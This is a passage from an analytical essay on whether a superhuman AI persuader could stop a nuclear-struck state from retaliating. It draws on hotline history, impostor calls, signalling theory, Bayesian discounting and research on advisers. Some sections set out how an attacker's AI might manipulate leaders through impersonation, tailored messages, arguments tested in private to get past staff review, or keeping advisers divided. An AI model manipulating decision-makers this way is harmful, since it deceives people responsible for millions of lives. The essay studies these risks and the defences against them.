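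The hotline between Washington and Moscow might fail during a nuclear exchange, when a persuader would need it most. Miller cites the strategist Desmond Ball, who concluded in 1991 that it could not keep the two capitals connected through such an exchange. The equipment has changed since then, and it is not publicly known whether the new system would survive. An attacker planning to talk the victim out of retaliating would have to spare the lines it meant to use, which would be difficult if the same attack was supposed to cripple the victim's command system.

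### Calls and summits

Leaders' phone calls come much closer to the conditions in which AI has done well. *From the Hotline to the first video call* (2021) describes the usual American procedure. A duty officer in the White House sets a time with the other capital and arranges an interpreter. Experts may listen in, and officers take verbatim notes. The leader hears the other leader's voice and can interrupt, but generally needs the interpreter to understand what is said.

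In December 2021 Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin talked by video for two hours. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so if interpretation takes half the time and the leaders share the rest equally, each can say about 4,500 words in two hours. This is more than twice what an AI typically writes in a persuasion experiment. A leader reading an AI's suggestions from a screen could therefore convey many facts.

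Aides normally arrange such calls in advance, though, so a persuader could use one more easily in the months before an attack than in the ten minutes a president might have to decide whether to launch. After a strike there might be time for a call, if the lines still worked and the leader would take it. Even a leader who listens may not change course. Biden and Putin spoke twice more as Russian troops gathered around Ukraine, the last time on 12 February 2022, and Russia invaded 12 days later. Those calls show that reaching a leader may not be enough, although Biden was not a superhuman persuader.

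A summit gives a persuader the most time. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev spent about ten hours together at Reykjavik in 1986. But a summit usually takes weeks to arrange, so one seems very unlikely in the hours after a nuclear strike. Somebody would also have to deliver the AI's arguments in person.

### How Putin, Xi and Kim get information

An outsider would struggle to reach any of these three without going through their staff. Putin said in 2018 that he had no smartphone, and journalists who cover the Kremlin say he relies heavily on paper folders prepared by his security services. During the pandemic he made many visitors quarantine before meeting him. Several foreign leaders still phoned him repeatedly before and after the invasion of Ukraine.

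The Communist Party's General Office manages the flow of documents to Xi Jinping and other top leaders. Some are internal reports that state journalists write for officials and do not publish. Chinese officials have been reluctant to answer the phone in a crisis. Kurt Campbell, then Biden's chief adviser on Asia, complained in 2021 that crisis lines to China rang in empty rooms. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

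Foreigners know least about what Kim Jong Un reads, but he can be easy to reach when he wants to be. He and Donald Trump exchanged more than two dozen letters. In June 2019 Trump suggested on Twitter that they meet at the Korean border, and Kim was there the next day. But in 2025 the website NK News reported that North Korean diplomats in New York had refused to accept a letter from Trump. The same two men were in power both times, so the difference was Kim's interest in talking.

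### What impostors have achieved

If a leader would refuse to talk to a persuader, the persuader might pretend to be someone else. Pranksters have done this to several heads of government with little equipment. In September 2023 two Russian comedians, Vovan and Lexus, got through to Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, by posing as a senior African Union official. She spoke for several minutes about European weariness with the war in Ukraine. The call didn't change Italian policy, but when the comedians published the recording that November, her office admitted the mistake and her diplomatic adviser resigned.

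A hoax call in November 2008 had more serious effects. Two days after gunmen began attacking Mumbai, someone posing as India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, reportedly got through to Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and threatened war. Pakistan put its air force on alert. The danger eased after the American secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, reached the real Mukherjee, who denied making the call, though Pakistani officials at first insisted it was genuine.

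An impostor has apparently frightened the government of a nuclear state during a crisis, but calming one would probably be harder. Zardari's government risked fairly little by believing the caller, since an alert is a precaution it could cancel later. A leader who believed a false message that no attack was coming might lose the chance to launch before the warheads landed.

A more ambitious fake targeted Ukraine in March 2022. Hackers put a false surrender announcement on a Ukrainian television channel, and a video circulated in which President Zelensky appeared to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. The head did not quite match the body, and the voice was wrong. Ukrainian officials had also warned the public two weeks earlier to expect such a fake. Zelensky quickly posted a video denying it, and there is no sign that any unit surrendered.

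Fakes have improved much since then. In June 2025 someone used AI to imitate the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, in text and voice messages. CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows* lists the targets as three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. The impostor used an account on the messaging app Signal and left voicemails for at least two of them. The State Department thought the impostor was probably trying to get information or access to accounts. Fortune (2025) reported that the department had discovered the attempt and warned every American embassy by early July, but officials did not explain publicly how they found out. Nothing suggests that any of the targets complied.

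Better technology would remove the visual flaws that helped give away the fake Zelensky, but the real Zelensky and the real Mukherjee could still have exposed the impostors by denying the messages. An impostor does best when nobody can check with the person being imitated, which may be the case in the few minutes before a missile lands or after an attack has cut the phone lines. But cut lines might also keep the impostor from getting through, and a leader can always hang up on an unexpected call.

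The publicly known cases are probably a biased sample, because pranksters publish their successes while an intelligence service that had fooled a president would keep it secret. These cases show that impostors can reach people at the top of government, but not how often they do so or how much they could achieve.

### Refusing to listen

A state that fears persuasion can restrict contact with its leader. It might refuse live calls in a crisis and accept only written messages, or announce that its leader will not speak to anyone who has attacked it. Such an announcement could deter an attacker even if the leader might later break the promise. The attacker must be confident before it strikes that someone will listen, so making access uncertain is almost as effective as cutting it off.

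States already stop answering for other reasons. North Korea stopped answering South Korea's calls in February 2016, when Seoul closed a jointly run industrial park in response to missile testing, and didn't resume until January 2018. It stopped again in April 2023. Russia suspended the work of NATO's offices in Moscow in 2021 and told the alliance to contact the Russian ambassador in Belgium. However, Petrov (2026), in *МИД РФ подтвердил наличие экстренной линии связи между Россией и НАТО*, reported that an emergency line remains.

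However, a leader who ignores the enemy's lies will also miss the enemy's true explanations. Washington and Moscow agreed in 1971 to use the hotline to tell each other about missile launches and other military activities that might be mistaken for an attack. Such warnings help only if they reach the right people. In January 1995 Norway told Russia in advance that it would launch a research rocket, but the notice never reached the radar crews, who raised the alarm. Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated before the rocket fell harmlessly into the sea.

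A suspicious leader would still have a reason to keep a line open after fighting has begun. Thomas Schelling, the economist who proposed a hotline in 1958, argued that enemies could not stop a nuclear war without some way of communicating. A leader whose country has been struck might want to know whether the attack was an accident, or to agree a ceasefire before more cities are destroyed.

Governments still seem to worry more about too little contact than too much. During Biden's presidency, the historian Bernd Greiner told DW that communication between the American and Russian militaries had almost broken down, a situation he considered worse than at the height of the Cold War. In November 2026 Jared Kushner, Trump's envoy, called for emergency lines between Russia, NATO and Europe that nobody could cut (Kommersant, 2026). He wanted them to prevent conflict, but a state afraid of AI persuasion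 would have to weigh that benefit against the risk that a persuader would use the lines.

It could get most of the benefit by allowing only short written messages. The terms that Robert Kennedy gave Dobrynin fit into a few sentences, and a warning about a stray missile would be shorter still. A limit of, say, 200 words would allow both but prevent the long, fast conversations in which an AI is most persuasive.

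Short messages would still lose the emotion that a meeting can convey. Dobrynin told Moscow that he had never seen Robert Kennedy so upset, which may have helped convince the Soviet leadership that time was running out. An AI could imitate distress on a video call, so a cautious state might insist on meeting a known envoy in person. Its leaders would then have to wait for an ambassador's report, the kind of delay the hotline was built to avoid.

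## How leaders discount what an enemy tells them

A leader whose country has just been struck might receive a message promising that the attacks will stop if the country does not retaliate, and would have to decide how far to believe it. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem for decades and can say fairly precisely when an enemy's words should change someone's mind.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

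A message is cheap talk if sending it requires no sacrifice and a liar could send it as easily as an honest speaker. In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modeled how much cheap talk can convey. In their model, a sender who knows something that a receiver does not sends a message, and the receiver then makes a decision that affects them both. The receiver can learn more when their interests match more closely.

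Suppose the sender knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the receiver has to guess it. The sender would like the guess to be 0.1 too high. The receiver cannot trust an exact figure, because the sender would always want to add a little to it. But the sender can credibly say whether the number is above or below 0.3. The receiver then guesses the middle of the range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". A sender whose number is 0.2 wants a guess of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so lying would not help. If the sender wants the guess to be 0.25 too high or more, the receiver can't learn anything from any message.

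*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) gives the example of an employer, who can't normally trust applicants when they say they have the experience for a better-paid job. But if the job is flying a plane, an applicant with no experience has a good reason not to lie about it. At the other extreme, cheap talk conveys nothing in two-player contests where one side's gain is always the other's loss.

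Nuclear enemies usually share an interest in avoiding further destruction, but this does not make an attacker's promise not to strike again believable. The attacker wants the enemy leader to hold fire whether or not it plans another strike, so it would make the promise either way.

A sincere attacker would need a costly signal to be believed, meaning an act that an insincere sender would be unwilling to imitate. In 1997 James Fearon, the political scientist who doubts that even a superintelligence could defeat nuclear forces, distinguished two kinds. A state can sink costs by spending something it cannot get back, as when it mobilises troops, or tie its hands by making a public commitment that would be painful to break. After a nuclear strike, the attacker might sink costs by destroying some of its remaining missiles in view of the victim's satellites, or tie its hands by letting a neutral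 country's soldiers occupy its launch sites. Both would take far longer than sending a promise, and a state could do either without a persuasive AI.

### How far a message should move a leader

Bayes' rule gives the belief a leader should hold after receiving a message:

P(sincere | message) = P(message | sincere) × P(sincere) / P(message)

Here P(message) is the overall chance of receiving such a message, from honest and lying senders together.

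A convincing presentation gives a leader no evidence that an offer is sincere if a lying attacker's AI could make its offer sound just as convincing. Suppose a leader thinks an offer is 30 per cent likely to be sincere, and that sincere and insincere offers would each sound convincing 90 per cent of the time. Out of 100 such offers, 27 of the 30 sincere ones and 63 of the 70 insincere ones would sound convincing. Of those 90 convincing offers, 27 would be sincere, which is still 30 per cent.

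| What the leader observes | Chance if the sender is honest | Chance if the sender is lying | Belief that the offer is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| A convincing offer, when liars are as convincing as honest senders | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| A convincing offer, when liars are clumsy | 90% | 45% | 46% |
| A costly act | 90% | 20% | 66% |

Each row assumes the leader starts out 30 per cent sure that the offer is sincere. Even the costly act leaves a one-in-three chance that the offer is a trick. For the leader to be 95 per cent sure it is sincere, liars would have to match the act only about 2 per cent of the time.

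If a persuader is known to have superhuman skill, its eloquence is therefore worthless as evidence. The leader can learn something from a convincing offer only if a liar would probably have been less convincing, and an AI that can make anything sound good can lie just as convincingly. If the AI made lies sound even better than the truth, so that they were convincing 99 per cent of the time, the leader's belief should fall to 28 per cent.

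This suspicion would hurt honest governments too. A president who had launched a missile by accident could once hope that awkward, obviously human distress would help to show the launch was a mistake. If the other side assumes that an AI wrote the apology, the distress is no longer evidence that the president is telling the truth.

The calculation assumes that the leader knows who is speaking, which an attacker might hide. It also describes what a leader ought to believe, and people don't follow Bayes' rule very closely. In the experiments on forewarning, people who knew about AI's power to manipulate still changed their views about half as much as people who didn't. So a superhuman persuader could gain something from eloquence even when eloquence isn't evidence that it is telling the truth. But even without the arithmetic, a leader can see that an enemy with a brilliant AI would sound sincere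 whether or not it was.

Scott Alexander, whose Bill Clinton comparison supports the case for superhuman persuasion, has also defended refusing to be persuaded. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Alexander (2019) recalls a friend complaining that many people lack the basic skill of believing arguments. Alexander agreed at first, but realised hours later that the skill would be terrible to have. To a non-expert, a crank who writes books about Venus being a comet can be as convincing as a real historian.

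*Epistemic Learned Helplessness* takes its title from a psychology term for people or animals that stop trying after failing repeatedly. If somebody had a good argument that historians were wrong about the whole Early Bronze Age, Alexander would agree that it made complete sense and then refuse to change his mind even slightly. He gives the reason in the first row of the table, which is that if false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, sounding convincing is no evidence that an argument is true.

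A leader could treat an enemy's AI in the same way, admitting that they can see no flaw in its argument and firing anyway. This defence doesn't require cleverness, and a better argument doesn't weaken it. But the leader would then do whatever they already intended, even if it was a mistake.

### Whether a leader could check the argument instead

Refusing to be persuaded looks less sensible if the argument is correct. A reader on the discussion site Tildes raised this objection in a thread called *epistemic learned helplessness*, writing that anyone who meets a sound argument against a belief they cannot justify should give up the belief and is irrational not to.

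In logic, though, an argument is sound only if its reasoning is valid and all its premises are true. Alexander would presumably accept an argument he knew to be sound, but he can't always tell whether one is.

Checking an argument can work the same way as a costly act. Suppose a leader's staff would approve 90 per cent of sound arguments and 20 per cent of false ones. If the leader had thought a conclusion 30 per cent likely, an argument for it that passed would raise that to 66 per cent, as the costly act did, whoever made the argument.

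A superhuman persuader with a good enough model of the staff could spoil this check by testing its arguments privately and sending only the one most likely to pass. If it had ten false arguments, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of fooling the staff, the chance that at least one would succeed is 89 per cent (1 − 0.8^10). The staff's approval would then be almost no evidence that the argument was true, and the leader's belief should fall back to about 30 per cent.

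Ten real arguments would not fail independently, because people who catch one trick will often catch a similar one. The AI would also have to predict how a group of foreign officials would react, which is harder than writing a good argument. Still, the example shows why finding no mistake in an argument is weaker evidence that the argument is sound when a very capable opponent chose it.

Leaders can still check some of an enemy's claims safely. They can have a mathematical proof verified, or use a satellite photograph to see whether a certain city is still standing. An enemy's AI could usefully point a leader to evidence in the leader's own radar data that a supposed attack was a flock of birds. It would have much more trouble convincing the leader of what its own government intends, because the leader has no comparable evidence to examine.

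### How people rate an enemy's proposals

People often rate a proposal lower because an adversary made it, even when they can read the full text. Psychologists call this reactive devaluation. *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) reports three studies that tested it on people from both sides of a real conflict.

In the first study, Israeli Jews read a peace plan written by the Israeli government. Those told it came from the Palestinians liked it less than those told the truth. In the second, Jewish and Arab citizens of Israel both rated a Palestinian plan less favorably when the researchers attributed it to the other side. Arabs and Jewish hawks also thought a proposal attributed to a dovish Israeli government was bad for their people and good for their adversaries, while Jewish doves did not.

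Some of this discounting is reasonable. An enemy's support for a plan is evidence that the plan favours the enemy, especially if the plan's terms are vague. During the Cold War, the American congressman Floyd Spence took this reasoning to an extreme, arguing that the Russians would accept an arms treaty only if it was in their interest, and that it therefore could not be in America's. That would follow if every Soviet gain were an American loss, but both countries gained from a lower risk of nuclear war.

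In their third study, Maoz and colleagues examined whether people interpret a proposal's terms differently depending on who wrote them. If they do, better wording might not solve the problem. A leader who would take "an immediate ceasefire" from an ally to mean an end to the killing could take the same words from an attacker to mean a pause in which the attacker can reload.

Reactive devaluation does not always happen, though. In 2006 interviewers asked 450 Israelis to imagine the results of new polls on the Geneva Accords, an unofficial peace plan. Hearing that most Palestinians supported the plan made no detectable difference to whether respondents would vote for it. They were influenced by the views of other Israelis, with 57 per cent saying they would vote for the plan if most Israelis supported it, compared with 39 per cent if most opposed it. However, Palestinian support for a plan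 gives Israelis less reason to distrust it than Palestinian authorship would, and both give far less reason for distrust than a message from a state that has just used nuclear weapons.

Costly signals don't always overcome distrust. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments with members of the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The people most likely to change their beliefs were those who needed reassurance least. The signals therefore drove opinions further apart, whereas the usual theory predicts that they would converge.

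Bayes' rule could explain only part of this. By that rule, the costly act in the table would raise a deeply suspicious person's belief from 10 to 33 per cent, less than the rise from 50 to 82 for a neutral person. But the smallest rise, from 80 to 95, would be for someone who already trusted the sender. Kertzer and colleagues attribute their result to motivated scepticism, people's habit of accepting information that fits their wider beliefs and dismissing information that does not.

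The participants were ordinary Americans, and a head of state might be more careful with evidence. But if leaders react similarly, an attacker's AI could most easily reassure those who already doubted that the attacker was hostile, and very few leaders would still doubt that after a nuclear strike.

### What moved the White House during the Berlin crisis

Historical records give a rough measure of how much a government discounted an enemy's words. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min, 2018) stud ​ies the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963, which began when Nikita Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to leave West Berlin. At its most dangerous point, in October 1961, Soviet and American tanks faced each other 100 yards apart.

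Katagiri and Min collected more than 18,000 American documents. Nearly 4,000 came from the State Department and mostly recorded what Soviet officials had said in private. Another 10,700 were translations of public broadcasts and press statements, and about 3,700 were internal White House papers. The researchers divided all the documents into passages of about 300 words and read some 1,900 of them. They then trained a statistical model to classify the rest by whether they expressed Soviet willingness to use force or concern about it. They also added 91 hostile acts from newspaper reports, including the building of the Berlin Wall and seven nuclear or missile tests. In most of the others, Soviet or East German forces held up Western military convoys.

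They then compared the three kinds of signal with the number of White House passages expressing worry, which averaged about 2.5 a week. One additional hostile act eventually raised that number by 12 to 16 per cent, depending on the statistical model. A private threat from a senior Soviet official raised it by 5 to 8 per cent. Public threats had no detectable effect.

The weak effect of public threats is hard to reconcile with the theory of costly signals, in which a public commitment is more believable than a private one because it is harder to back out of. Katagiri and Min think officials can't easily tell which public statements matter, because governments make so many of them, to several audiences at once. Private messages are fewer and more focused.

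If noise is the main problem, a persuasive AI might help. It could write private messages much clearer than a typical diplomatic note and tailored to the leader reading them. The leader would then understand what the attacker was promising, but might still not believe it.

The figures are also a limited guide to persuasion. They concern threats, which a government has good reason to take seriously even when they are probably bluffs. Acts and worries that occur in the same week may have a common cause. Officials may also write more papers about Soviet resolve without changing their minds about it. Still, the study shows that an enemy's private words had some influence, roughly half as much as acts such as stopping a convoy.

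Even dramatic acts can fail to convey a message. In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the United States put its forces on worldwide alert to show the Soviet Union its resolve. Katagiri and Min write that many Soviet leaders thought President Nixon had done it to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal.

### Private words that do inform

Political scientist Robert Trager argues that many of his colleagues have been too quick to dismiss private diplomacy. His main example is from the autumn of 1876, when Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied delicately that it could not guarantee its neutrality and did not want Austria permanently weakened. Germany had moved no troops and said nothing in public, yet from then on Russia expected it to support Austria. A Russian diplomat later wrote that this was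 why his government dropped the idea of war.

The reply was informative because it was risky. Once Russia believed that Germany might oppose it, Russia could look for other allies, build up its army or stop helping Germany elsewhere. A German government that cared little about Austria would not have wanted to provoke such a reaction. Trager uses money to explain how this kind of signal differs from a costly one. If sending a message costs $100, it is a costly signal. If sending it is free but the receiver responds by taking $100 from the sender, it counts as costless, but the prospect of losing the money still discourages lying.

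Large demands can be informative for a similar reason. Trager's *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* points out that a state that asks for more may lose a compromise it could have had without fighting. In 1859 Austria privately rejected a deal for both it and the kingdom of Piedmont-Sardinia to pull back their forces, and insisted that Piedmont go first. Other governments concluded that Austria was ready to fight, and it went to war that April.

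These examples would help a state that wanted its rival to take a demand seriously before any attack. But they are threats, so they count as coercion here. They worked because of the risk the sender took and didn't depend on unusual eloquence.

A false promise of peace helps a state that plans to attack because it makes the other side relax, whereas a bluffed threat makes the other side prepare for war, which the bluffer would rather avoid. Trager's model includes states that are determined to fight and hide it to catch the other side unprepared. A leader who had just lost several cities would suspect an attacker offering a truce of doing the same.

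An attacker could still look for a reassuring message that a liar would be afraid to send, such as the positions of its own missile submarines. These would be easy to send, but an attacker planning another strike would not want its victim to have them. The victim would need some way to confirm the positions, and the attacker's admirals would strongly object to revealing them. A superhuman AI might be very good at inventing such offers. It would then help more by finding something its government could safely prove than by persuading the leader.

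A receiver can also learn more when it hears from several senders or about several issues at once. Trager's *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* describes other theorists' work showing that cheap talk can then reveal information that it could not reveal on a single issue. A state that would exaggerate all its demands may still be honest about which it wants most, since it gains nothing by getting the less important one instead. An attacker could probably convince a leader that it cared more about territory than about money, but the leader still wouldn't know whether the attacker would keep its promise afterwards.

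In his 2017 book *Diplomacy*, Trager tested his ideas on British diplomatic records from 1855 to 1914. The reviewers in Maddux, Hall and colleagues (2020), *Roundtable XI-16*, admired the book but doubted how widely its findings apply. Todd Hall noted that European diplomats of that period were experienced and broadly agreed on the rules. Marcus Holmes added that most of the intentions in the book concerned the next few days, weeks or months, and that a state can change its mind later. This is a serious limitation for a leader deciding whether to retaliate, because the attacker might sincerely intend to stop now but decide otherwise next month, when it no longer fears retaliation.

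### Leaders who trust their own impressions

In practice, leaders sometimes judge an enemy's intentions without waiting for costly signals. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) draws on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to examine how American and British officials judged their enemies' intentions. Intelligence agencies mostly counted weapons, while political leaders relied on their own theories and expectations and on vivid information, meaning information that is concrete, personal and emotionally involving. A face-to-face meeting with the other side's leader provides some of the most vivid information available, even if everything said there is cheap talk.

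Leaders have sometimes believed an enemy's lies, which is probably the best evidence that a persuader could overcome the Bayesian reasons for discounting what an enemy says. The most notorious case is that of Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, who met Adolf Hitler in September 1938 and wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed to be a man who would keep his word. Hitler, a skilled liar, had reassured him in person about a matter on which millions of lives depended. Six months after the meeting, German troops marched into Prague.

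Chamberlain, however, went into the meeting already believing what Hitler told him and badly wanting it to be true. Yarhi-Milo quotes him as saying in March 1938, just after Germany had absorbed Austria, that seizing the whole of Czechoslovakia could not be Hitler's policy. An AI might fool a leader like this before any attack, when he could still hope that the other side's aims were limited. That hope would be much harder to keep after a nuclear strike.

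The opposite problem arose when Anwar Sadat, Egypt's president, flew to Israel in 1977 to offer peace. His foreign minister resigned over the trip. Holmes recounts in the Maddux and colleagues roundtable that Israeli defence officials still worried it was a trick, and that Menachem Begin, Israel's leader, was not convinced Sadat wanted peace. The two countries signed a treaty 16 months later, but only after long negotiations over what each would do.

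### How Reagan changed his mind about Gorbachev

Ronald Reagan's change of mind about the Soviet Union is the most encouraging precedent for persuading a hostile leader. In 1983 he called the country an evil empire. In Moscow in May 1988, at his fourth summit with Mikhail Gorbachev, he said those words belonged to "another time, another era". By then he was calling Gorbachev a friend.

Reagan gave much of the credit to these meetings. He wrote that there was a chemistry between him and Gorbachev, and he repeatedly cited his impressions of Gorbachev as evidence that Soviet policy had changed. Jack Matlock, his ambassador in Moscow, thought that Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, came to rely on their personal instincts once they started meeting Soviet leaders. Intelligence reports had little effect on either of them.

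The dates suggest that Soviet actions played a larger role. Reagan and Gorbachev first met in Geneva in November 1985, and the following month Reagan was still saying that he had seen no break with past Soviet behaviour. They met again at Reykjavik in October 1986, yet Yarhi-Milo finds that Reagan still regarded Soviet aims as expansionist until mid-1987. Gorbachev had made many proposals by then, but few of them had required the Soviet Union to give up much.

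Reagan's view changed as Gorbachev gave up more. In 1987 Gorbachev accepted American terms for a treaty banning medium-range missiles, under which the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. In the spring of 1988 Soviet troops began to leave Afghanistan. Gorbachev also proposed competitive elections, term limits and independent courts, which threatened the Communist Party's hold on power. According to Yarhi-Milo, the withdrawal and the domestic reforms finally persuaded Reagan and Shultz that Soviet intentions had changed.

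Actions that required sacrifice were not enough by themselves, since many other American officials did not react to them as Reagan and Shultz did. The intelligence agencies thought Gorbachev's policies were a tactic and did not revise their view until mid-1989. Caspar Weinberger, who was defence secretary until late 1987, wrote in 1990 that neither the missile treaty nor the retreat from Afghanistan meant that Moscow had given up its aggressive plans. He had spent far less time with the Soviet leaders than Reagan or Shultz had, but he had also started out more hostile than either of them, so more meetings might not have changed his mind.

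It seems that Reagan's conversations with Gorbachev affected how he interpreted Soviet actions but could not have replaced those actions. At their meetings, Reagan gave Gorbachev lists of people who wanted to leave the Soviet Union, and by late 1987 some of them were receiving exit permits. This was easy for Moscow to do, but Reagan had asked for it personally, and he took it as a real deed. An AI that understood a leader well might find small gestures that are easy to make but would matter a great deal to that leader.

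Gorbachev's larger concessions were convincing partly because they could have ruined him politically. *Getting Your Message Across*, a doctoral dissertation, examines nine attempts by Soviet leaders to reassure the United States during the Cold War. It concludes that American officials believed those that put the leaders' political position at risk, for instance by going against the military's interests. Signals that required sacrifices only from the country did less to convince them.

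An attacker's AI would have to reassure a much more hostile listener than Gorbachev did, and in far less time. He needed more than two years to reassure American leaders, and he had not attacked their country. He also took most of the risks himself, whereas an attacker would be asking its victim to take them by not retaliating.

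## Advisers and others who would also have to be convinced

Ronald Reagan came to trust Mikhail Gorbachev while his intelligence agencies and his former defence secretary still did not. Reagan had years to watch what the Soviet government did and make up his own mind. A leader who had to respond to a nuclear attacker within minutes or hours would depend much more on advisers to find out what had happened and to judge what the attacker was offering. In some countries the leader would also need other people's agreement, or at least their obedience.

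### How advisers shape what a leader hears

According to *The Role of Advisors* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2025), advisers influence a leader in a crisis by giving counsel, controlling the agenda and applying political pressure. They also filter information and frame the options. Suppose an attacker's AI sent a long, careful case for holding fire. A duty officer might pass on a two-line summary, an intelligence chief might add that the same government had lied the week before, and a general might bring three plans for retaliation and none for restraint. The leader could then reject the AI's case without reading any of it.

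Sometimes a proposal never reaches a leader because nobody wants to be the one who raises it. The political scientist Alexander George repeats an example from the Nixon administration in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972). Only the Army, and mainly the branch that specialised in biological weapons, really wanted America to keep them. But neither the secretary of defense nor the secretary of state would take the political risk of recommending a change. The question reached Nixon only through a new system of formal policy studies, and he then renounced the weapons. An official who recommended not retaliating after a nuclear strike would be taking a far greater risk.

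The choice of advisers seems to have a large effect on policy. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, collected records of 2,685 meetings between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. They used the career histories of 1,134 participants to estimate how hawkish, or inclined to favour force, each one was. Participants at the 80th percentile of hawkishness were 72 per cent more likely than those at the 20th to recommend coercion or conflict.

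The meetings produced 950 decisions about adversaries, of which 702 were hostile. Going from the most dovish mix of advisers to the most hawkish more than tripled the expected number of hostile decisions, while the president's own hawkishness had no clear effect. The result for presidents is weak evidence because there were only eight. Presidents choose their advisers, but the advisers' effect remained when the researchers compared meetings under the same president.

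An attacker might therefore gain more by winning over an adviser than by writing to the leader. Jost and colleagues note that a hawk who argues against conflict may be especially convincing, although hawks seldom do so. A general with a reputation for toughness would be the most valuable adviser to win over, but probably also among the hardest to persuade.

### Governments that encourage disagreement

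George wanted leaders to use disagreements among their advisers instead of suppressing them. In the system he called multiple advocacy, the leader makes sure that somebody argues for each serious option, and helps the weaker advocates so that rank or staff size does not settle the debate. A custodian watches for breakdowns in the process and corrects them. George thought the president's national security adviser should do this job but should not also recommend policies or carry them out.

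A government whose advisers debate openly would be difficult to fool. If an attacker promised to stop after one strike, somebody would have the job, and the staff, to find reasons to doubt the promise. Somebody else would have the job of arguing for restraint, and the leader would hear that case from a trusted colleague instead of an enemy. Open debate would therefore help an attacker with a sound argument for holding fire and hurt one that relied on a lie.

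Economic models of advice support George's preference for balance. In one model, a leader who has heard from one expert may learn nothing from a second who leans the same way, but always benefits from hearing two who lean in opposite directions.

Debate is less useful when nobody knows the facts. In 1954 President Eisenhower's advisers argued vigorously about whether to bomb the Vietnamese forces besieging a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu, and he decided against it. George considers this an unusually effective case of multiple advocacy, but concludes that none of the participants had an adequate analytical basis for their position. Advisers who had just lost contact with half their country would know even less, and could check little of what an enemy's AI told them.

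George also warned that crises with little time and great stress strain multiple advocacy just when it matters most. He cited simulations in which people facing a crisis looked for and considered fewer alternatives, although in other experiments moderate stress made people more inventive.

Even in a democracy, leaders can punish advisers who dissent. In February 1965 Vice-President Hubert Humphrey argued against bombing North Vietnam, and the White House shut him out of its main discussions for months, until he supported its policy.

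Saunders (2017), in *No Substitute for Experience*, thinks George paid too little attention to this kind of politics. She argues that a leader's own knowledge of foreign policy determines how well advisers perform. An experienced leader notices what is missing from a briefing, and advisers prepare more carefully because they expect to be questioned. An inexperienced leader can get a detailed explanation of a proposal and still be unable to tell whether it is right. Advisers are also more likely to give such a leader proposals that sound more certain than they are.

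Saunders compares the American wars against Iraq in 1991 and 2003, in which many of the same officials advised a father and then his son. George H. W. Bush had been an ambassador, head of the CIA and vice-president, while George W. Bush had almost no foreign policy experience. Two weeks before the 2003 invasion, the younger Bush asked General Tommy Franks about plans for afterwards. Franks said there would be "lord mayors" in the main cities and towns, and Bush seemed satisfied. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, had the stature to challenge the plans, but other officials had already sidelined him. Saunders acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, partly because the attacks of 11 September 2001 came between the wars.

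No leader would have experience of deciding on nuclear retaliation, because nobody has ever struck a nuclear-armed state with nuclear weapons. By Saunders's reasoning, even a leader with long experience of diplomacy would rely heavily on the officers who plan and rehearse the response.

Advisers might help an attacker just by disagreeing with one another, even if none of them accepts its argument. According to Karlin (2025), during the American intervention in Lebanon in the early 1980s, some of Reagan's advisers at the State Department, the CIA and the White House wanted American forces directly involved on one side of the civil war. The Defense Department opposed this, and Reagan was unwilling to decide clearly between them. Such indecision would help a nuclear attacker, because a leader who cannot decide does not launch, so an AI might only need to keep the advisers arguing. This would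 not work against a state whose forces fire unless the leader stops them.

### Circles that punish bad news

In 1982, during the Iran-Iraq War, Saddam Hussein reportedly asked his ministers for frank advice. The health minister, Riyadh Ibrahim, suggested that Saddam step down for a while to make a ceasefire easier. Saddam had him executed, officially over a scandal involving bad medicine. Ministers who remember such a case are unlikely to bring a dictator an enemy's argument for giving way, even a very good one.

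Fear can also keep advisers from challenging an enemy's lie once the ruler believes it. In the spring of 1941 Joseph Stalin was convinced that Germany would not invade that year, and German deception encouraged him to expect an ultimatum first. His spies sent many warnings before Germany invaded on 22 June. But in March the head of military intelligence, Filipp Golikov, advised him to treat reports that war was inevitable that spring as British or perhaps German disinformation. Stalin had purged several of Golikov's predecessors and had them shot.

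An attacker's AI could exploit advisers like Stalin's if it gave the ruler one reassuring belief, because the frightened advisers would then defend that belief. But Stalin wanted to believe he had more time, and he believed it only until Germany invaded. A dictator might similarly be fooled into thinking that no nuclear strike was coming. After the strike, the attacker would need him to believe something much less welcome, and his officials would have little reason to suggest it.

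Tyler Jost, who led the study of presidential meetings, examines in his book *Bureaucracies at War* how governments get information to their leaders. ChinaTalk's *CCP Wartime Decisionmaking*, an interview with Jost, describes leaders who gradually cut themselves off from their own sources of information, including Mao Zedong, Deng Xiaoping and Lyndon Johnson. In a review of Jost's book, Mastro says its main argument is that the design of a state's security institutions explains misjudgments better than its type of regime or its leader's personality. The arrangements that give leaders the best information also give officials more power to threaten them.

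The interview describes China's institutions under Xi Jinping as siloed, meaning that agencies share little with one another. A well-placed deception could therefore last longer, because an agency with evidence against a message may never see the message. A true warning could equally fail to reach anyone able to confirm it.

### Whether groups are less biased than individuals

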